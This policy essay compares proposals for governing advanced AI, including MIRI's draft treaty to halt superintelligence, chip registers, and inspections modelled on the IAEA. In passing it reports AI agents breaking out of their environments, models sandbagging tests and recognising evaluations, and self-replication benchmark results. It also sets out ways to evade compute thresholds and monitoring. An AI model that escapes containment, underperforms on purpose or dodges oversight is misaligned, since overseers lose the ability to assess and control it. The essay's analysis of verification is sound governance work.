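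This weakens the claim that governments can't control software, at least while it runs on a company's own computers. It also gives other countries a better reason to want an agency, since a decision in Washington cut off their hospitals and businesses as well as American ones. But an agency has become less attractive to the United States, because the US government can already see new models early and decide who gets them, and it would have to share both powers.

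The American system would also be an awkward first case for Trager's standard-setter. In September, six large AI and chip companies signed a White House safety accord that has no formal means of enforcement. An auditor who read the federal rules in December 2026 would therefore find mostly voluntary promises, along with an export-control power that officials can use at short notice. The United States would fail a strict standard. Members would then have to either stop buying American AI, which few could manage, or grant an exception that every other country would notice.

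One option is for many smaller markets to act together. In a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU admit only AI systems that have passed mandatory tests and independent audits. American and Chinese companies would have to meet these requirements to sell there, even if neither government signed an agreement. But the countries would have to agree among themselves, and China is competing to recruit some of them. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

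## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence, with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a far more demanding plan than those of Trager and colleagues or Belfield. It covers governments and armies as well as companies, whereas Trager and colleagues' 2023 design excluded armies and Belfield did not say whether inspectors could enter a military data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen treaty articles with commentary. Members would have to stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, and admit inspectors.

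Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think companies may soon build it without knowing how to make it reliably pursue what people intend, a problem researchers call alignment. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that human extinction would follow. Scher and colleagues do not ask governments to be that certain. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that regulators of nuclear power would never accept such a risk.

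Members might lift the halt once alignment research had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that its methods worked, and governments could control misuse. The exact conditions remain open. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) calls the text a sample treaty, meant to show that a worldwide halt is possible.

### A council of two

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and classify research. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council's members would fund the budget.

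An earlier version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was closer to the IAEA. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a yearly conference, where each country would have one vote, and a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a council seat, and elected countries would hold the other ten for two-year terms. All agency members would pay dues on a scale based on the UN's, and most council decisions would need only a majority.

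The newer structure is quicker, and it takes into account that neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on an international agency to check on the other. But other countries lose most of their influence. The two founders can amend the agreement for everyone, whereas under the earlier draft any member could have blocked an amendment.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a problem for any treaty that China signs. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

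### Limits on training

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Trager and colleagues suggested the same number, but only as the point at which a company would need a licence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same computation every year. They compare the cap to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships they already had.

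By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the treaty, their owners could keep using them but could not spend more than 10²³ further operations retraining any one of them. Many of these models are public, so governments cannot recall them but can prevent large modifications.

A developer needs permission to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It must first report its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before training starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees something worrying. Developers can train models below 10²² operations without telling anyone.

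The body may make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. Otherwise, a Brazilian company that wants to train a mid-sized translation model needs signatures from two foreign inspectors, either of whom can refuse. If Brazil thinks the Chinese inspector is protecting a Chinese competitor, it can complain only to a council on which China has a veto. The earlier draft treated 30 days without an answer as approval, though the agency could extend the deadline.

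### Registering and moving the chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The agreement measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many.

The authors chose 16 to match the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

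10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the reporting threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Larger clusters are much faster, so Scher and colleagues would register them first.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations (permission needed) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (banned) | Target for registering such clusters |
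|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives every member 120 days to find, list and move all clusters above 16. The paper estimates that even an honest government would miss that deadline for the smallest clusters. Other members could not easily tell that government from one hiding chips.

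Each member keeps a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. It must announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are, under their current owners, if inspectors can monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters would usually have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as many companies already do with rented computers.

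At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. If these checks fail, the agreement requires the owner to switch the chips off.

The same system would also cover the factories that make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors would follow each new chip from production to installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

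Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Belfield's export controls would not cover those devices. MIRI's version would give outsiders a much stronger reason to join, but it could cut a poor country off from everyday electronics because of a dispute about superintelligence.

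### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, since new ideas could let developers train a banned model with a permitted amount of computation. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The restrictions would apply to methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, to ways of spreading training across many small sites, and to better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

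The earlier draft went further, restricting any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

Each government would set up an agency to warn researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Watching those few hundred is plausible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the authors admit that some other approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

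Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. A ban on publishing machine-learning methods would affect many more people and would probably revive the argument.

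### Informants, spies and surprise inspections

A government could still hide a project from the register. Scher and colleagues count on insiders to report it and on other countries' intelligence services to find it. Members must protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum, and no confidentiality contract can stop an employee from reporting a violation. Members also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of surveillance, a rule taken from older arms-control treaties.

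The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, which conflicts with its duty to protect informants' identities. Under a literal reading of the rule, it would have to send Beijing a Chinese engineer's report about a hidden Chinese data centre. The drafters would need to add an exception, because otherwise engineers would have good reason not to report what they know.

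A member can request a challenge inspection if there is credible evidence about a site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours but does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's agreement, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the text does not exclude the accused country, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The earlier draft required only a majority of 15.

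The authors may have accepted this because the two countries would run their own intelligence operations anyway, and because a veto would itself be suspicious. But American analysts who suspected a hidden data centre would learn nothing more about it from a Chinese refusal.

### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the agreement calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

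Any member may take such action alone, against another member or a non-member, if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree in advance not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that its own strike was excessive.

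The legal basis for enforcement is doubtful. Scher and colleagues invoke self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and a country training a forbidden model has not attacked anyone. Members can give up their own right to retaliate, but not the rights of a country that never joined.

The proposal responds that governments would use force against such a threat regardless of any treaty, and that written rules would warn potential violators and give others a standard for judging an attack. This is a fair argument for being open about the use of force. However, one precedent it cites is the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, and a government that expected the same could scatter its chips and shut inspectors out.

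A reader commenting on an online copy of MIRI's essay *The Coalition* pointed out that force would be most dangerous between the two founders, since both have nuclear weapons. The reader hoped the two would focus on keeping the technology from everyone else, which would be much less risky.

A country could not easily escape the agreement's limits by withdrawing. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that period, hand over or destroy its registered chips and its equipment for making more. It would remain a possible target afterwards. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it left with its reactor intact. The proposal also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

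### Armies and intelligence services

The training ban applies to governments, including their armies, but does not restrict how armies use AI they already have. Officers could use a frontier model from 2025 to choose targets, and engineers could keep improving software that recognises tanks if they stayed within the limits on training. The agreement would therefore do little about the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva.

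The treaty would subject military data centres with more than 16 H100-equivalents to inspection. The technical body could rely more on automatic checks there and send in fewer foreigners, provided it still learned enough to rule out forbidden training. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair.

Even so, the agreement covers state facilities more fully than nuclear safeguards do, since those exempt the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) stresses that its plan would stop superpowers from developing the technology, as well as terrorists and smaller states. In this respect it resembles the chemical weapons treaty. The founders' privilege is their vetoes, which would matter most at a secret military site, where the authors also expect foreign intelligence to be weakest.

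### The price the authors accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, and companies and investors would lose money. The United States would give up its lead over the nearest Chinese company, which they put at only about six months. *The Coalition* notes that the Second World War took more than 40 percent of American output at its peak. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less than that, but accepts that it could slow economic growth.

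Inspections could leak secrets. The treaty would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site, and the technical body would have to record who looks at sensitive data. These rules would stop somebody from copying a file, but an expert could still remember a clever method. For this reason, the proposal by Trager and colleagues keeps foreign inspectors out of the leading companies.

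The proposal also acknowledges that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and gather chips in a few places. It argues that the present race is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger, and in a country without independent courts the safeguards might not be enforced.

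Some safety researchers have a different objection, which is that a long halt would prevent them from studying more capable models under tight control. They want to do this partly because such models could help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call relying on that help an irresponsible gamble, since early versions of such systems may be neither trustworthy nor good enough at alignment research.

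### Would governments agree to it?

The proponents do not claim that governments are ready. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) designed a similar "pause button" for large training runs, drawing mainly on mechanisms that MIRI researchers had collected. They do not assume that the political will or the technology exists yet. A separate article in the online magazine Persuasion calls for a moratorium but concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

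MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss creates it. MIRI also proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips within its own borders. They would then set up direct communication between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would agree on limits only after testing inspections together. The hotline the United States proposed in September 2026 would fit the second step.

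*The Coalition* lists seven alliances to show that rivals can cooperate under threat, including the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. None of the seven lasted longer than ten years by MIRI's dates, and a halt might have to last for decades. The allies could also see the enemy's armies, whereas MIRI admits that the danger from AI is less clear and does not come from a hostile state. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer with time.

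Waiting for that clarity would weaken the agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training. They warned that more capable models would also need controls on their everyday use, which are more intrusive and harder to verify. Models have improved greatly since then. Under the draft, OpenAI could not have done much further training on the agents that broke out of their environments in spring 2026, but it could have kept running them.

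## What inspectors could check: nuclear material, chips and software

MIRI's treaty and Belfield's agency would both need inspectors who can find chips and determine what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades developing tools for a similar job. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of these tools and assesses whether each could have an AI counterpart, how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how soon it could start. It takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Some of the IAEA's tools involve collecting documents and news reports, which analysts can do for any technology. Others depend on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium, and one of the most useful, environmental sampling, has no good counterpart in AI.

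### What is physical in AI and what is not

Chips are the easiest part of AI to inspect because they are physical objects made by a concentrated industry. Their production depends on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and a special fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this concentration makes MIRI's plan to track every new chip technically feasible, but does not consider whether governments or companies would agree to it.

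Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps around a million with no known owner. An inspector who knows the owner would still need to find out which building the chips are in.

The rest of AI is information. A trained model is stored as computer files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An inventory check can show that plutonium is missing, but it can't show that someone has copied a model, because the original stays in place. The largest models run to terabytes, which Ansari says may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to detect. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

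Training methods are even less tangible, because a researcher can carry an idea in their head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is respecting limits on research. They include whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations, which are closer to police work than to measuring plutonium. Inspectors also can't tell from the hardware what people use it for, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or pick out military targets.

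Critics are right that inspectors cannot contain finished models or ideas the way they contain uranium. Their objection is weaker for training the largest models, which still takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Physical checks could support an agreement limited to such training, but not one about how people use the models afterwards.

### The nuclear tools and their nearest counterparts

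The table compares the main IAEA tools with their closest AI equivalents. Ansari's ratings run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| IAEA tool | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low feasibility at present (Krawec) | A body with the power to demand it |
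| Material accountancy | Chip register, and a count of the operations performed | Register near-term; counters built into chips require R&D (Ansari) | A complete list of existing chips; counters that owners cannot alter |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in server halls, tamper-detecting enclosures for chips | Cameras exist; enclosures require R&D (Ansari) | A link between an untouched chip and the work it does |
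| Environmental sampling | Electricity records | Currently deployable for coarse detection (Ansari) | A trace that shows what the electricity was for |
| Satellite imagery | The same | Reliable above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) | A visible sign of smaller sites |
| Special inspections | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres | Currently deployable (Ansari) | A right of entry; evidence of past work |

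### Declarations and accounts

Krawec's equivalent of a nuclear inventory is a report listing every chip, memory unit, network device and cooling system at a data centre. Companies could produce one without new technology, but Krawec gives it a low rating, mainly because no organisation can require it. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because developers already publish "system cards" on their models' abilities and risks.

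Krawec gives a high rating to a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. Twice a day, the agency's software gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and each analyst checks the entries for certain countries. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Epoch AI has already compiled a catalogue of large data centres from building permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites in its catalogue hold about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large and visible sites, but the figure suggests that public information could only supplement declarations, not replace them.

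Chips suit accountancy in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, as they count fuel assemblies. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari expects this method to be ready soon and cites an estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

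However, counting chips does not show how they have been used. Diverted plutonium is missing from the store, but a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for the computations the chips had run.

A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days if the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed. The owner's declared jobs should add up to that total. But if inspectors knew the average speed only to within five percentage points, their estimate could be off by 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than enough for a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a cluster's realistic speed and power use among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

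A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would reduce this error. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could alter the readings through the chip's built-in software. An alternative design would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its licence runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype.

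Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. A programme that began in early 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari projects that chipmaking could spread to more countries sometime between 2032 and 2036, after which governments could no longer insist on the features.

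### Seals, samples and satellites

Inspectors can use seals to monitor plutonium, but a sealed server can switch to a different job in seconds. Cameras and seals could show that nobody had removed chips or rewired them into a larger cluster, but inspectors would also need a continuous record of what the chips were doing.

Ansari argues that such equipment, like IAEA seals, can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence. A company would probably attack the software, and existing security methods can largely prevent such attacks. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The government could do more damage by planting a flaw at the design stage or in the factory, so that every chip gave false reports.

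Of the IAEA's tools, environmental sampling is the hardest to replace for AI. Unlike uranium enrichment, a finished training run leaves no particles for inspectors to collect, only records that its owner can delete. Electricity meters may show that a site used ten megawatts day and night, but not whether it was training a model, forecasting the weather or mining cryptocurrency. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises a false alarm.

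The people who did the work are probably the closest thing to a lasting trace. Three of the six kinds of check that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start these with little preparation. Their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so a small team of trusted officers would be hard to expose.

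Satellites can help inspectors find large data centres. About 10,000 H100 chips draw 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

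The IAEA covers its nuclear sites with a core of about 275 inspectors. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, many of them not used for AI. That is no more than the number of nuclear sites the IAEA covers, so an inspectorate of similar size could probably visit them all. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and inspectors could visit only a small sample of those.

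A special inspection of a suspected data centre would be technically simple, but the operator could delete the evidence of a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would still find the chips. Under MIRI's rule that clusters must be declared, finding an undeclared cluster would be enough to establish a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had done.

### How efficiency shrinks the site that inspectors must find

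Suppose a company declares a training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The assumptions are realistic. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. At the speeds assumed here, that many chips would take nearly five months to finish it.

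Now suppose a government hides 1,000 of the same chips in an ordinary commercial building, where satellites would probably miss them, and runs them for a year:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about an eighth of 10²⁶, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency improves eightfold in about 14 months. A year-long run started at the hidden site then, with the methods of the time, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

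The sixfold figure is uncertain. If the gain were threefold, the wait would be 23 months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a 60-fold gain for developers who are catching up, which would cut the wait to six months. One commenter objected that the post counted models whose developers had wasted a lot of computation, which made later models look unusually efficient. The hidden site's engineers would also need to know the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. Even then, they would only match a model from more than two years earlier. A model that old might matter little in an open race, but it would matter a great deal if everyone else had agreed to stop.

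The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not drift in this way, because it depends on physics and on weapon design, which changes slowly. If it fell sixfold a year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 would be about 4 kg after one year and 0.7 kg after two. The agency would have to keep replacing its measuring equipment and inspection schedules.

Recent models already fall below some proposed training-compute thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数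 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than before, and that the panel leave a wide safety margin. But each reduction brings more sites under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold drops, the search for hidden sites fails first, while inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about.

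Developers can also get around a threshold without any new discovery. They can train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit, or they can divide a run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could have been disguised as 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Start-ups have trained small models on machines spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links, but it is unclear whether this could work for frontier models.

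Some developers would prefer to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

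According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on a general index of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. AI still has no unit of measurement comparable to the kilogram for plutonium. Kaplan recommends combining several measures, including tests of finished models and auditors based inside companies.

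### Whether inspectors need to match the model

Rost (2026) raises another objection in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that an inspector has to be about as capable as a model to judge what it can do. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who enriched the uranium. Tests show only how a model responded to particular prompts. A tester who knows less than the model may not think of the right question, and may not notice if the model deliberately does badly. Rost cites research in which models recognised with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being tested.

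The UK's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release. It has reported that models can complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require more than ten years of professional experience. The models also succeeded in over 60 percent of benchmark tasks related to copying themselves to other computers, though the institute thought they were unlikely to manage this in the real world.

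Testers can establish such results without matching the model's abilities, because success is often easy to recognise. If a model breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a hidden file, the tester only has to check that it is the right file. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because tests can miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Rost's argument is therefore a strong objection to certifying models as safe, but a weak one to warning that they are dangerous.

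Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem, so the IAEA's conclusions about many countries cover only declared material. An AI inspectorate could take similar care by reporting which dangerous tasks its staff tried, how long they spent and what access they had. Governments would learn less from such a report than from a certificate, but they would be less likely to rely on a false conclusion.

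The British institute's most obvious weakness is legal. Companies can withdraw its access, and it cannot block a release. Rost rates the institute's power to correct or halt a model as "failing", but concedes that the study cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of highly capable models. A law could strengthen the institute without solving the problems posed by highly capable models.

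A recent review at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn with better access. The company let METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

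Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risks. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. The IAEA also keeps much of what it learns confidential, but Anthropic had invited METR in and decided what the public could read.

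Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that US law require government agencies or licensed organisations to test models. Independent assessors would also work inside companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The assessors could see internal tests that a company would prefer not to mention, but they still could not prove that a model had no hidden abilities.

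### Military secrets and military work

Armies have more reason than companies to keep inspectors out. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, they will be wary of registering where their data centres are. The number of chips would indicate how much computing power an army could use in a war. Its data, code and drone logs would reveal what its software can recognise.

Nuclear experts have tried to protect such secrets with equipment that shows only a result. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to measure radiation from a closed container. Inspectors would see a green light if the container held at least an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it did not, without learning anything about the warhead's design. The three never put the system into routine use. It could work only because weapons-grade plutonium gives off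 recognisable radiation.

Military AI has no such signature. Suppose one team trains a model to find lorries in aerial photographs for a delivery company, and another trains the same kind of model to find tanks. They may use identical chips, similar amounts of electricity and almost the same code. Ansari cites software that identified AI training among other computing work with 95 percent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even a perfect version could not tell these two teams apart. An inspector would have to look at their photographs and labels, which an army would want to hide.

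An exemption for military work would therefore be easy to abuse. A government could call a forbidden training run military and refuse to let anyone check. An army could also rent computers in a commercial data centre, so inspectors could not avoid military work by staying away from bases. A limit on computation is easier to verify because it applies whatever the purpose. Inspectors could enforce it at a military site without learning what the model was for, provided they could reliably measure the computing power used.

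### Checking a training run without seeing it

Several groups are working on ways to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file so they can detect any later change. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random. A secure computer repeats the training for those intervals and reports to the inspectors only whether the results match the saved copies. Power meters on the original machines help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

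Both sides would have to trust the secure computer, and no such shared machine exists yet. If either the United States or China built it, the other would suspect a hidden way to copy the data. Repeating a large training run does not always produce exactly the same numbers, so honest work could fail the comparison. A dishonest developer might also prepare false records that pass it. Ansari rates this kind of proof as requiring R&D.

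Chips can also produce a signed record of the program they ran while keeping the data encrypted. The H100 has a commercial version of this feature, but Ansari reports that it does not cover work spread across many chips, such as frontier training. A third method would be to copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust, which could remove one of the main political obstacles. The paper describes AI verification as a new field.

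Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but they warn that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend running trial programmes and paying experts to try to defeat the equipment. Governments could begin in commercial data centres, where a failed test would expose fewer secrets than in military ones.

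Baker and colleagues also worry that equipment for monitoring chips could help a government or a large company spy on competitors, and that equipment for switching chips off would give its controller power over other countries' hospitals and banks. They would therefore require several parties to approve any such action. Ansari thinks remote switches would be technically possible after more research but calls their political prospects speculative, because countries that import chips would be reluctant to let a foreign government disable them.

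Inspectors can use this equipment only at sites they know about, so even a perfect version would not reveal the 1,000 chips in the ordinary commercial building. A sales record, an intelligence agency or an employee who reported them would be more likely to do so.

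## Whom each body covers, who consents and who pays

A tip about hidden chips helps only if an international body covers the site and the host government has agreed to admit that body's inspectors. As of December 2026, no AI body covers military sites or has any government's agreement to inspect them.

### Crime, war and civilian AI

Besides the bodies and proposals already described, the table includes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in July 2026.

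| Body | Status in December 2026 | Crime or war | Systems covered | Whose conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Operating since 1957 | War | Civilian nuclear material, not the arsenals of recognised nuclear-weapon states | States |
| UN centre in The Hague | Operating; merger proposed | Crime | AI used by police, courts and criminals | Authorities that ask for help |
| UN centre in Geneva | Operating since June 2026 | War | Military AI | Armies and suppliers, by advice only |
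| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Text due by 2028 | War | Autonomous weapons | States |
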